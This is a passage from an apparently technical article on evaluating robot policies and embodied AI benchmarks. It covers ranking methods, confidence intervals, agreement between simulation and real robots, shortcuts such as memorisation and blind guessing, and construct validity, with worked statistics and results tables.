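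The tester then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one did better, and explains why. The preference can reflect differences that the progress score doesn't. Testers regularly gave both policies the same score but clearly preferred one, for instance because it moved faster or hesitated less.

To turn the preferences into a ranking, one standard method is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

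P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If A's ability is 1 higher than B's, testers should prefer A in 73% of comparisons. The fitting program searches for the abilities that make the recorded preferences most likely. It can therefore rank two policies that were never compared directly, as long as both were compared with others in the pool.

The model assumes that conditions are the same in every comparison, but here they vary. If a task is so hard that both policies fail, the tester's preference is weak evidence of which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for task difficulty and for how well each policy suits each type of task, which the program also estimates from the preferences. The resulting ranking was more accurate than the plain model's.

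RoboArena's first study tested seven policies on one kind of robot, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper, at seven universities. Testers made 612 comparisons, each between two policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 trials, and the researchers made a reference ranking from each policy's average progress. RoboArena's ranking was much closer to this reference than the ranking from an ordinary lab test of 17 fixed tasks with 44 trials per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

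The check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the reference uses the same scenes as the comparisons and includes the trials that the testers compared, while the ordinary test used other scenes. Still, the result supports the idea that a policy meant for any kitchen needs testing in many places, even if each place is a little different.

RoboArena's public records had grown to 3,883 sessions and 10,783 trials by 17 July 2026, according to Claru's *roboarena datadump 07 17 2026* (2026). The Star's *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking* (2026) reported that in June the Chinese start-up Spirit took first place ahead of two projects from Nvidia, which had developed the benchmark with Stanford, Berkeley and others. But the ranking now marks entries with few comparisons, and Spirit's was one of them. Some teams that volunteered as testers also often failed to finish the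 comparisons assigned to them. If testers are more likely to drop a session when a particular policy is losing, the remaining sessions will overstate that policy's performance.

Showing that one policy is slightly better than another takes many comparisons. If testers prefer policy A to policy B 55% of the time, a study that relies only on direct comparisons between them needs nearly 800 to have an 80% chance of showing that A is better. That is about a fifth of all the sessions RoboArena had recorded by July.

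### How much can ten trials show?

Suppose a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials. Its true success rate, meaning the share it would achieve over a very long run, could be well above or below 70%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it about 95% of the time. Wilson's method, which works fairly well for small samples, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

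where p is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96. The last column of the table shows what a second policy would have to score, in the same number of trials, for a standard test (Fisher's exact test at the 5% level) to find a difference.

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate | Second policy's score that shows a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | 1 or fewer; no higher score is enough |
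| 35 of 50 | 56% to 81% | 24 or fewer, or 44 or more |

With ten trials per policy, a score of 10 out of 10 isn't enough to show that a policy is better than one that scored 7. With fifty trials each, a policy needs an 18-point lead over one that scored 70%. The true gap has to be larger still for a study to be fairly sure of observing such a lead. A study needs about 290 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 70% success rate from an 80% one. At three minutes per trial, that is 29 hours of robot time, not counting scene resets.

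All of this assumes that the trials are independent. Ten trials with the cup in the same place give little evidence about what happens when the cup is somewhere else.

A small number of trials can show which of two tasks is harder when the difference is very large. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm that put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The 95% confidence intervals are 76% to 99% and 3% to 30%, so the puzzle piece is clearly harder. Averaging the two tasks to 52% would hide this difference.

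### Measuring whether a simulator agrees with reality

Li and colleagues want a simulator to rank policies in the right order, so that a team can use it to choose between two versions of its own system. They don't require it to reproduce real success rates. Researchers test the ranking by running the same policies in simulation and on real robots and comparing the scores.

The usual measure of agreement between simulated and real scores is Pearson's correlation r, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on the ranks. Li and colleagues added a third measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. For correctly ordered pairs it is 0. MMRV is the average of each policy's largest violation, so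 0 is perfect.

Here are success rates, in percent, for four invented policies. The two cases have the same simulated scores but different real-robot scores.

| Policy | Simulator | Real, case 1 | Real, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 80 | 90 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 5 | 10 | 10 |

In case 1, the simulated scores differ from their mean of 45 by 20, 30, −10 and −40, and the real scores differ from their mean of 50 by 30, 20, −10 and −40. The products of the paired differences add up to 2,900. The squares add up to 3,000 in each list, so r = 2,900 / 3,000 = 0.97. Despite this high correlation, the simulator ranks the top two policies in the wrong order, so a team relying on it would choose B.

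Spearman's correlation is 0.8. The only violation is between A and B, whose real rates differ by 0.10, so MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.05. In case 2, the same swap lowers the real rate the team gets by 30 percentage points instead of 10. Spearman's correlation is still 0.8 because the ranks haven't changed, but MMRV triples to 0.15.

Real-robot tests can also rank policies incorrectly. If policy A's true success rate is 80% and policy B's is 70%, and each gets ten real trials, A scores higher only 60% of the time, they tie 18% of the time, and B scores higher 22% of the time. So when a simulator and a small real-robot test rank two similar policies differently, the simulator's ranking may be right. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also warns that Pearson's correlation becomes unstable when the real success rates are close together.

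Pooling several tasks can also hide errors. Suppose two methods score 90% and 80% on an easy task with real robots, and 20% and 10% on a hard one, and the simulator swaps the two methods' scores on each task. The correlation over all four pairs of scores is still 0.96, because the simulated scores are much higher on the easy task than on the hard one, even though they rank the methods wrongly on both. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 pairs of method and task for its correlations, since four methods per task are too few for stable ranks. It sensibly also reports MMRV for individual tasks.

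### What SIMPLER found, and later doubts

Li and colleagues called their simulated environments SIMPLER. They thought a simulator mainly had to match the real test in how the arm responds to commands and in what the camera sees. To match the arm's response, they adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed recorded movements of the real one. To match the camera's view, they pasted a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

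On tasks with a Google robot, such as picking up a drink can and opening a drawer, six robot policy versions had an average r of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.056. Choosing policies by their prediction error on recorded demonstrations, a common shortcut, gave an r of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. The six included one model at three stages of training, one of them barely trained, and a high correlation is easier to get when policies differ so widely in ability.

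Appearance mattered a great deal, and making the simulator only partly realistic could do harm. On the drawer tasks, MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching. It worsened to 0.142 with the background and drawer matched but not the arm, and improved to 0.050 with all three matched. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulator's original arm colours, but succeeded 29% of the time with one adjusted set. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the change than another policy.

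That sensitivity is a problem for ranking, because a mismatch may hurt one policy much more than another. *AutoEval* found this in 2025. SIMPLER sometimes agreed well with real robots, but the policy Open-π0 did very poorly at putting an aubergine in a simulated sink and often succeeded with a real one. The paper concludes that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the policy, so a good correlation for old policies doesn't guarantee one for a new policy.

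Rankings from 2026 still have different winners:

| Ranking | Who runs it | Robots | Top robot policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboArena, June | universities and Nvidia | real | Spirit's model, after few comparisons |
| RoboLab-120, around June | Nvidia | simulated | Nvidia's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy |
| REAL, simulation list, November | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | simulated | π0.5, by the company Physical Intelligence |
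| REAL, real-robot list, November | the same | real | InternVLA-A1.5 |

NVIDIA writes on its RoboLab page that RoboLab scores correlate strongly with RoboArena's. The simulator can also run many more trials than real-robot tests can. The policy π0-FAST succeeded in 98 of 420 trials in one group, so its true success rate is probably within about 4 points of 23%. But NVIDIA runs every test itself, so the list includes only the models it selects, and Spirit's model wasn't among them.

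The two REAL lists use different tasks, 98 in simulation and 50 on real robots, so they don't show how well simulation agrees with reality. 凤凰网's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026), another Chinese news report, gives 42,000 trials for ten models in simulation and 5,000 for ten models on real robots. If the real-robot trials were spread evenly, each model had ten per task. That is enough for an overall ranking, but far too few to say which model is better at any one task.

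### The hardest tasks in late 2026

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that offers evaluations to model developers, combines many benchmarks into one rating, the Robot Intelligence Index. A model with a 400-point lead has 10-to-1 odds of scoring higher on the same benchmark. In November GPT-6.2 Astra had 2,051 points and π0, the leader in October 2024, had about 1,250, so Astra's odds of outscoring π0 were about 100 to 1. The leader's odds of outscoring π0 had doubled about every five months for two years, and about every five weeks since September.

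These are odds of doing better than a weak policy, so they can be enormous even when the better system fails most of the time. On RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots, the top language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of model use, which works out to about three minutes and $12 per attempt.

Playground projects that if the pace since September continues, the top model would complete nine in ten tasks within a year, for about $12 each, purely by failing less. At the two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter. The first projection depends heavily on two releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added 281 points in eight days.

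RoboDojo (without the "RC") has 42 simulated tabletop tasks for a pair of arms, according to *HexaShell* (2026), but *RoboDojo* (2026) also has a separate ranking for real robots. A report that a model "leads RoboDojo" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which ranking.

Robots' Last Exam, published on 28 November 2026, tests models on whole jobs, such as making bubble tea or scanning goods at a till, using simulated robots in simulated workplaces. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, gives results for nine models on 16 complete workflows. Each model attempted each workflow once in each of two versions. In the first, the models controlled two free-floating grippers with no arms. Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the second, they controlled a simulated two-armed robot on wheels,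 and none completed any workflow.

A model that succeeds 10% of the time still has a 19% chance of scoring zero in 16 attempts, so the result for any one model is weak evidence. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for nine models all scoring zero, but it could well explain the gap between Fable's score of five and Astra's score of one.

As in BEHAVIOR, success on separate skills didn't carry over to whole tasks. Opus 5.5 completed 39 of 80 subtasks that started from a prepared state, but only two of the 16 workflows.

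Because the exam is simulated, its developers also tested it on a real pair of arms. They had GPT-6 Astra write control programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag, adjusted the programs in simulation, and then ran them on the real arms. The overall success rate on the real arms was 85.6%, and each task scored 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation. That gap is small, even though the tasks involve liquids, contact and soft materials, which simulators often get wrong. But these are short tasks that nearly always succeeded in simulation, so the test provides little evidence about a five-hour coffee order. It also used programs from only one model, so it can't show whether the simulator ranks models correctly.

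A Chinese industry report cited in 科技日报's *具身智能机器人沪上接受“大考”* (2026) found a much larger gap, with the same robot's success rate up to 77 points lower in real homes than in simulation. Both figures can be right, because the exam's developers had matched the dimensions, cameras and grippers in simulation and reality, whereas nobody builds a simulator to match each home a robot might enter. A fall of 77 points may therefore come from unfamiliar homes as much as from inaccurate simulated physics.

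### Time, control and cost

Some failures appear only on a real robot or in a simulation that doesn't wait for the model. Language models often pause for seconds between movements, which Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, calls far too slow for most robot tasks. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on 12 benchmarks with up to ten times the usual step limit, and then on eight arrangements of real robots. It judged that, on the real robots, Astra couldn't plausibly raise its success rate by taking more time, and that the demonstrations it learned from were expensive to record. The study introduces a prototype benchmark with a clock that keeps running while the model computes its next action. A simulator can have such a clock, so this difference between simulated and real tests depends on how the benchmark is designed.

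Simulators are much better at changing one thing at a time. Li and colleagues varied the background, lighting, table surface, clutter and camera position separately. New plain table colours lowered success by 4% on average on the real robot and 2% in simulation, while new patterned surfaces lowered it by 25% and 24% respectively. Finding the effect of patterns in a lab takes many careful trials, and it is hardly possible with RoboArena. Atreya and colleagues, who introduced RoboArena, say that a benchmark where testers choose their own scenes is badly suited to such experiments.

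The simplest argument for simulation used to be its lower cost. SIMPLER ran about seven times faster than real trials on one consumer graphics card. When a language model controls the robot, however, running the model accounts for much of the cost, and that part is the same in simulation as on a real robot. Fable 5.2 averaged about five hours and 54 million input tokens for each workflow in Robots' Last Exam, which helps explain why the models got one attempt each. A result from a single attempt has as wide a confidence interval in simulation as on a real robot.

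A test on a physical robot can still use an unrealistic task. RoboArena's trials mostly involve picking things up and putting them down on a table, while the simulated exam requires a finished drink that matches the order. It isn't obvious which is better evidence of whether a robot could work in a café, because the real trials test how the arm handles objects in front of it and the exam tests whether the model can complete the whole job.

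For most comparisons, it makes sense to run many controlled trials in simulation and repeat a smaller set on real robots, with enough different policies to check whether they rank in the same order. The real-robot tests need to include new policies from time to time, because the *AutoEval* result means that past agreement may not last. RoboLab and RoboArena already form such a pair. Nvidia is involved in both, so their agreement would be stronger evidence if a group with no model in the ranking repeated the comparison.

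## Can an agent score well without the ability being tested?

Even with a good simulator and a reliable checker, an agent can score well on a benchmark by taking a shortcut, a method that doesn't require the ability being tested. Language models can recognise Blocksworld behind disguised names, and in ViPlan's household tasks one planner did as well with a blank image as with the real one. A model can also guess what a room probably contains, a robot policy can repeat movements it learned in an almost identical scene, and an agent with several cameras may need only one of them.

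### Guessing from common knowledge

Many questions about a kitchen have a likely answer whatever the kitchen looks like. Researchers check for this with a blind test, in which the model gets the question but no images.

OpenEQA was the first benchmark of free-form questions about videos of indoor scenes. Dang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a larger one, *ECBench*, with 4,324 questions about 386 videos. Before release, they tried to remove questions that could be guessed without the video. In each of three rounds, GPT-4o answered every question six times without the video, and people rewrote the ones it kept getting right.

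Even after that, GPT-4o scored 24% without the video. LongVA-7B, a small model that did see the videos, scored 40%, so more than half of its score could be reached without them. Scores with and without the video were closest on questions about the robot's own position and movements, such as how far away something is. Video-LLaMA2-7B scored 34% on these with the video, and GPT-4o scored 33% without it. GPT-4o has much more general knowledge than the small models, so this doesn't prove that they ignored the video, but their scores on these questions are only weak evidence that they used it.

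Guessing works much less well when the scene changes or contradicts expectations. The blind score was 9% on questions about changes during the video and 4% on questions designed to mislead, some about odd scenes, such as a kitchen with a toothbrush next to the stove.

Because GPT-4o did both the screening and the blind test, the 24% may also understate what a different model could guess.

### Training a model on the test questions

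A blind test shows what a model can answer from what it already knows, but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about sizes, distances and numbers of objects in videos of rooms. The answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". A model can learn this without seeing the test, because training questions from the same templates have the same pattern.

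The researchers split the test questions into five parts. They trained a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on four parts with the answers and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until the model had been tested on every part. Each question therefore went to a model that hadn't trained on it. The table gives the scores in percent:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space in videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 |
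| CV-Bench (objects and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar (chosen because the questions need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (academic knowledge, with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

MMMU shows why one check isn't enough. The text-only model learned nothing useful from MMMU's questions, but GPT-4o correctly answered 52% of the multiple-choice ones without the images, presumably from general knowledge.

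Brown and colleagues then removed 2,768 questions (54%) from VSI-Bench. They chose them with handwritten rules for each type of question, not with the text-only model. For example, they removed questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. To measure the effect, they trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that takes video as input, on 10,000 new questions generated with VSI-Bench's templates.

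| Test questions | Model | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | before training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| Original | after training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Reduced | before training | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| Reduced | after training | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

On the original questions, training added 20 points with the video and 19 without it. Since nearly all of the gain was possible without the video, the 20-point gain is not good evidence that the model became much better at understanding space. On the reduced set, training added 17 points with the video and 12 without it, so removing questions helped but left many patterns that the model could learn without the video.

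Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. Of the seven models tested, only the two with the highest blind scores showed a large effect. The targeted removal also changed what the test covers, because it took out 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore present the reduced set as a separate test.

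### Near-perfect scores in LIBERO

In LIBERO, a simulated robot arm moves household objects according to instructions such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". Robot policies usually learn from 50 human demonstrations of each task. The test uses the same tasks, with the objects starting in almost the same places as in the demonstrations. Many policies succeed more than 90% of the time, but a policy that had only memorised the movements could do so too.

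Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested directly for memorisation in *LIBERO-PRO*. When they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the gripper closed where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made nearly the same movements as before. When they moved the target object by increasing distances, the policies OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding at 0.2 units in the simulator's coordinates, and the stronger π0.5 at about 0.4.

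*An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports π0's scores on a benchmark that changes one thing at a time: the look of the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, or the surroundings. π0 scores 92.3% on the original tasks, 90.5% when the objects look different and 90.5% when the instruction is reworded, but zero when the objects move or the task changes. A policy that only replays movements would score about the same, since new colours and new wording don't change the correct movement. The average of these five scores, 55%, could therefore be mistaken for moderate robustness.

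*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 10,030 variants with seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates in percent for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA. The last column is for OpenVLA-OFT after extra training on more than 20,000 demonstrations in changed scenes.

| What changes | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | After extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (original LIBERO) | 94 | 98 | – |
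| position and angle of the main camera | 14 | 56 | 93 |
| starting position of the arm | 6 | 22 | 30 |
| wording of the instruction | 59 | 81 | 86 |
| lighting | 85 | 93 | 95 |
| textures in the background | 81 | 91 | 94 |
| noise and blur in the images | 79 | 79 | 89 |
| extra objects, or the target moved | 69 | 69 | 78 |
| all variants | 54 | 68 | 80 |

OpenVLA-OFT coped fairly well with reworded instructions without understanding them. When Fei and colleagues gave it a blank instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they instead named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually carried out the original task. The policy could select the movement by recognizing the scene.

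### How the newest policies do

Policies have improved a lot on LIBERO-Plus. None of those in the next table trained on its changed scenes. *X-World* (2026), *ZimaBlue* (2026), *ΔWAM* (2026) and Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, each present a new policy, while *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluates one called ABot-M0. Success rates are in percent:

| Policy | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Variants with a moved camera |
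|---|---|---|---|
| X-World | 98.5 | 76.5 | 52.6 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 80.0 | – |
| ZimaBlue | – | 86.7 | 58.1 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| CogACT2 | – | 94.6 | – |

Many policies still do poorly when the camera is moved. After training on LIBERO-Plus scenes, ZimaBlue's score on moved-camera variants rose from 58% to 95%, and its overall score rose by about 5 points. Scores with and without that training shouldn't appear in the same ranking, because a policy trained with moved cameras is again being tested on something close to its training data.

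LIBERO-PRO is still much harder when objects swap places or the task changes. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* presents PatchWAM, and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) presents VPP2. The other two new policies come from *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) and *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026). The figures for VPP2 and π0.5 are averages over the four groups of tasks, and RageVLA's position score is calculated from its published averages.

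| Policy | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| PatchWAM, September 2026 | 9 | 5 |
| HABILIS Brain 0, September 2026 | 18 | 21 |
| VPP2, October 2026 | 42 | 48 |
| RageVLA, November 2026 | about 58 | 52 |

Robustness scores depend as much on the choice of changes as on the choice of policy. π0.5 reaches about 86% on LIBERO-Plus in *ΔWAM*'s comparison, but averages only 11% over these two columns. Most LIBERO-Plus variants leave the target roughly where it was, and none requires a different task. A policy described as robust on LIBERO can therefore still fail when the bowl is placed where the plate used to be.

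RageVLA, a small model with 0.21 billion parameters, trained on about 130,000 simulated demonstrations in which nearly every object and piece of furniture was in a new position. Singh and Kanjilal say they took no layout from LIBERO-PRO. They knew which kinds of change it makes, but varied practice is also a legitimate way to learn to find objects. They did not vary the objects' colours and textures, and the policy scored lowest on long tasks with objects that looked different.

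### When the changed test is unfair

An agent can fail a changed task because the task is impossible. Zhou and colleagues therefore require every changed task to make sense and be physically possible, and never combine a new task with other changes.

The program that runs the test can still make the scores misleading. Singh and Kanjilal report that the usual programs check for the new goal but give the policy the old instruction. For example, if the old instruction names the soup and the new goal is to put the tomato sauce in the basket, a robot that follows the instruction will pick up the soup and fail. π0.5 completed 1% of the changed tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the new one.

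That is still far below 90%, and the mistake doesn't affect the scores for moved objects, so memorisation remains the best explanation for most of the drop. But the mistake makes the right-hand column of the last table hard to interpret. VPP2 and RageVLA are very unlikely to have completed half of the changed tasks without receiving the new instruction. A score near zero may mean that a policy ignored the new instruction or that it never received it.

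Later results show that tasks were still solvable after some changes. π0 had succeeded in 6% of the LIBERO-Plus variants with a different starting position for the arm, but ΔWAM succeeded in 96%.

A change can also be fair but unimportant for a particular use. Feng, Kang and colleagues turned upside down all the images in their multi-camera benchmark MV-RoboBench except those from the gripper cameras, and GPT-5's score fell from 56% to 38%. They argue that engineers control how cameras are mounted on a real robot and can correct the images. That is reasonable for a factory arm, but less so for a robot whose camera someone may knock out of place.

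### Does the agent need the extra views?

A benchmark may show several images of each scene and still not test whether an agent can combine them. A simple check is to run the same agent with one view, with all views, and with the extra views replaced by images from a different problem. If the agent does as well with one view as with all of them, the score doesn't depend on combining views. If replacing the extra views leaves the score unchanged, the agent is ignoring them.

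Feng, Kang and colleagues ran the first two of these conditions on four of MV-RoboBench's eight tasks. They left out the other four because some of the answers are visible only in particular views. For the single view, they kept the camera that showed most of the scene. The table gives GPT-5's scores in percent, with random choice at about 20:

| Task | One view | All views |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which object is nearest or farthest | 36 | 55 |
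| Placing objects on a 3D grid | 78 | 82 |
| Choosing a sequence of movements | 77 | 79 |
| Choosing a short movement | 66 | 68 |

Only the distance task clearly needs more than one camera. When choosing a sequence of movements, GPT-5 answered about five more questions correctly out of some 200 with the extra views. Its high scores on the last three tasks are therefore weak evidence that it can combine views, although the researchers describe these tasks as tests of multi-view reasoning. The weaker Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained less than one point on average from the extra views, possibly because it couldn't use them.

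Multiple-choice questions also let a model pick the most plausible option without checking that it is right. In a test of this, replacing the correct answer with "None of the above" in seven tasks lowered GPT-5's score from 57% to 13%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Most of the other models scored under 5%.

LIBERO provides a similar check for robot policies. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses a main camera and a wrist camera, and succeeds 97% of the time on the original tasks. A version trained with only the main camera succeeds 95% of the time, so the original tasks hardly require the wrist camera. When Fei and colleagues moved the main camera in LIBERO-Plus, the two-camera version succeeded 56% of the time and the main-camera version 10%. The wrist camera helps because its mounting doesn't change in any of the LIBERO-Plus camera variants, as *ViewDreamer* (2026) notes.

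Training a second policy without a camera is a better control than switching the camera off at test time, because a policy that has never seen a black image may fail for that reason alone. The second policy has a chance to learn to act without the camera.

The shuffled condition is rarer, but Singh and Kanjilal ran a similar test on RageVLA, which turns its main camera image into a list of objects and their positions before choosing a movement. They shuffled the positions in the list and left the camera images correct. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% over 200 episodes, so the policy does rely on the listed positions. It also succeeded 86.5% of the time when the target stood 28 cm from its usual place.

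Testing an agent with and without earlier images can also show whether its score depends on history. In AsgardBench, Claude and Gemini did slightly better without the previous image, so their scores there don't show that they can compare images over time.

### When guessing is part of the job

A robot that looks for a mug in the cupboards before the bathroom is using everyday knowledge, and a designer shouldn't remove that advantage. Brown and colleagues likewise let the designer decide whether to rewrite a guessable question, add more varied answers or accept the bias.

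An agent can use knowledge of where mugs are usually kept either to guide its search or to skip searching. In the mug problem, an agent that always answers "A" without looking is right half the time in ordinary kitchens, while one that opens the cupboards from most to least likely always finds the mug. If a tester hides the mug in D, the least likely place, the guesser is always wrong, while the searcher still finds it after four openings.

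A few unusual hiding places therefore distinguish the two agents. Too many, or a tight step limit, would lower the scores of agents that search sensibly.

### Controls for hidden facts and several views

*Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* recommends checking for leakage, meaning that test material or answers have become available to the model, and for ambiguity, meaning that people could read a task or its success condition in different ways. A test of partial observability or multi-view reasoning needs several more controls:

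| Control | What the result means |
|---|---|
| Run the model without images | A score above chance comes from the text and general knowledge. |
| Train a text-only model on part of the test, keeping all questions about one scene together | A gain on the remaining questions reveals patterns in the answers. |
| Use each view alone, then all views | If the best single view does as well, the score isn't evidence of combining views. |
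| Take the extra views from another problem | If the score stays the same, the agent ignores them. |
| Pair problems that share one view but have different answers | An agent that uses only the shared view gets at most half right. |
| Give the agent the complete state as text | If the score doesn't rise, hidden facts aren't what limits the agent. |
| Remove the history, then supply a correct record of it | The gap shows how much the task depends on remembering. |
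| Have people do the task with the agent's own cameras and actions | If they fail too, the task may be unsolvable. |

A classical planner can't provide the last control, because it has access to the full state and so can show that a plan exists, but not that an agent could find it from what it sees. ALFRED did this properly by having people do the tasks through the agent's camera.

Some of these checks need little computation. Training the text-only model on all of VSI-Bench took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor. Repeating whole episodes takes far longer when a single attempt lasts hours, as in Robots' Last Exam, but designers could run those controls on short subtasks instead.

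## When a score is low, what made the task hard?

Shortcuts make scores too high, but difficulties unrelated to the skill being tested can make them too low. Suppose a benchmark tests searching by having a robot find a mug in one of four cupboards and bring it back. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time may have opened the right cupboard on every attempt and failed only when it dropped the mug.

Psychologists who study exams call the ability that a test should measure its construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores support conclusions about that ability. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in a 1955 article, and Samuel Messick later described two ways for a test to fall short. It can leave out part of the ability, or its scores can depend on something besides the ability. If the extra factor makes the test harder, Messick called it construct-irrelevant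 difficulty. Typically, a pupil who is good at maths may fail a maths exam with wordy questions because of weak reading.

Using a real kitchen, a real gripper and a long chore makes a test closer to what a robot has to do, but it also adds reasons to fail that are unrelated to a specific ability such as searching. Removing these features makes the result easier to interpret but the test narrower. Designers also need tests on which the best models don't already score near the maximum. The easiest way to lower scores is to make tasks longer or images more crowded, but neither necessarily requires more of the ability they want to measure.

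### How small errors become low scores

Most planning tests are all-or-nothing, so one wrong fact can ruin a plan. The depth set of BW-PO, in which the front and side photographs of a scene seem to contradict each other, shows how strongly this affects scores. The two views disagree about 412 block placements across 110 problems, or 3.75 per problem. Suppose a model picks the correct view with probability p each time, its mistakes are independent, and nothing else goes wrong. It then gets every disputed placement in a typical problem right with probability

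p^3.75

The table compares this prediction with the plan success rates that Nguyen and colleagues observed:

| Model and role | Disputes settled correctly | Predicted plan success | Observed plan success |
|---|---|---|---|
| pure guessing | 50% | 7% | – |
| Gemma and Qwen, as planner or formalizer | 50–61% | 7–16% | 0–1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, as planner | 91% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, as formalizer | 93% | 76% | 71% |

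A model that settles nine in ten disputes correctly still fails more than a quarter of the problems. The formula can also give two weak models similarly low scores even when they differ a good deal in skill. Going from 50% to 61% correct adds about 9 points to the predicted score, while going from 80% to 91% adds 28.

The predictions for Gemini are close, but they assume its mistakes are independent, so they don't show how the mistakes are spread across problems. With 91% of disputes settled correctly, plan success could be anywhere from 68%, if no problem contained two mistakes, to 91%, if the mistakes all fell in the same few problems. The formalizer settled 93% correctly, so its lowest possible figure is 73%, but it scored 71%. A few of its plans must have failed for a reason the 93% doesn't count, such as a block it left out. The planner's 91% covers only the 64% of placements that its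 plans revealed, so its close match with the prediction is weaker evidence than it looks.

The formula predicts that the open models would solve 8 to 18 of the 110 problems, but they solved at most one. A fixed habit, such as always trusting the front photograph, could explain this. In the earlier five-block scene, a model with that habit would be right about the green block and wrong about the blue one. It would settle half the disagreements correctly but never get the whole state right. We can't tell from accuracy rates alone whether the models did this or made other mistakes as well.

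At 100 blocks, the assumption that mistakes are independent fails in the opposite direction. Each problem has 200 placements, 100 in the starting state and 100 in the goal. As perceiver, the role in which it only reports what each photograph shows, Gemini recovered 98.9% of them. Independent mistakes would give a plan success rate of 0.989^200, or 11%, but Gemini solved 84% of the problems. Its mistakes must be clustered, which is plausible because all 110 problems are built from the same 11 arrangements. For example, if Gemini missed 12 blocks in one arrangement and read the other ten perfectly, it would recover 98.9% of placements and solve 90 of the 110 problems, or 82%.

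So an accuracy of 98.9% can go with a score of 11% or 84%, depending on where the mistakes fall. Readers can tell these cases apart if a benchmark publishes both accuracy and score.

### More blocks or smaller blocks?

BW-PO's larger sets are meant to test how well models handle crowded scenes, but every image is 256 by 256 pixels, so adding blocks also leaves fewer pixels for each one. The table gives the approximate width of a block if all the blocks were visible and filled the image. Blocks are usually smaller than this because the photographs also show the tabletop and background. The last two columns show the share of true placements that each model recovered when acting as perceiver.

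| Blocks | Rough width of a block | Gemma-4-31B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 105 pixels | 99% | 100% |
| 12 | 74 pixels | 98% | 100% |
| 20 | 57 pixels | 87% | 100% |
| 40 | 40 pixels | 52% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 26 pixels | 10% | 98.9% |

Gemma's decline could come from the number of blocks or from their size, because the two change together. From 12 blocks upwards, but not at 6, the model also has to read the number on each block.

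Gemini's results show that the photographs contain enough detail to read nearly every block, so the small images don't make the task impossible. They may, however, make it a test of visual perception for weaker models.

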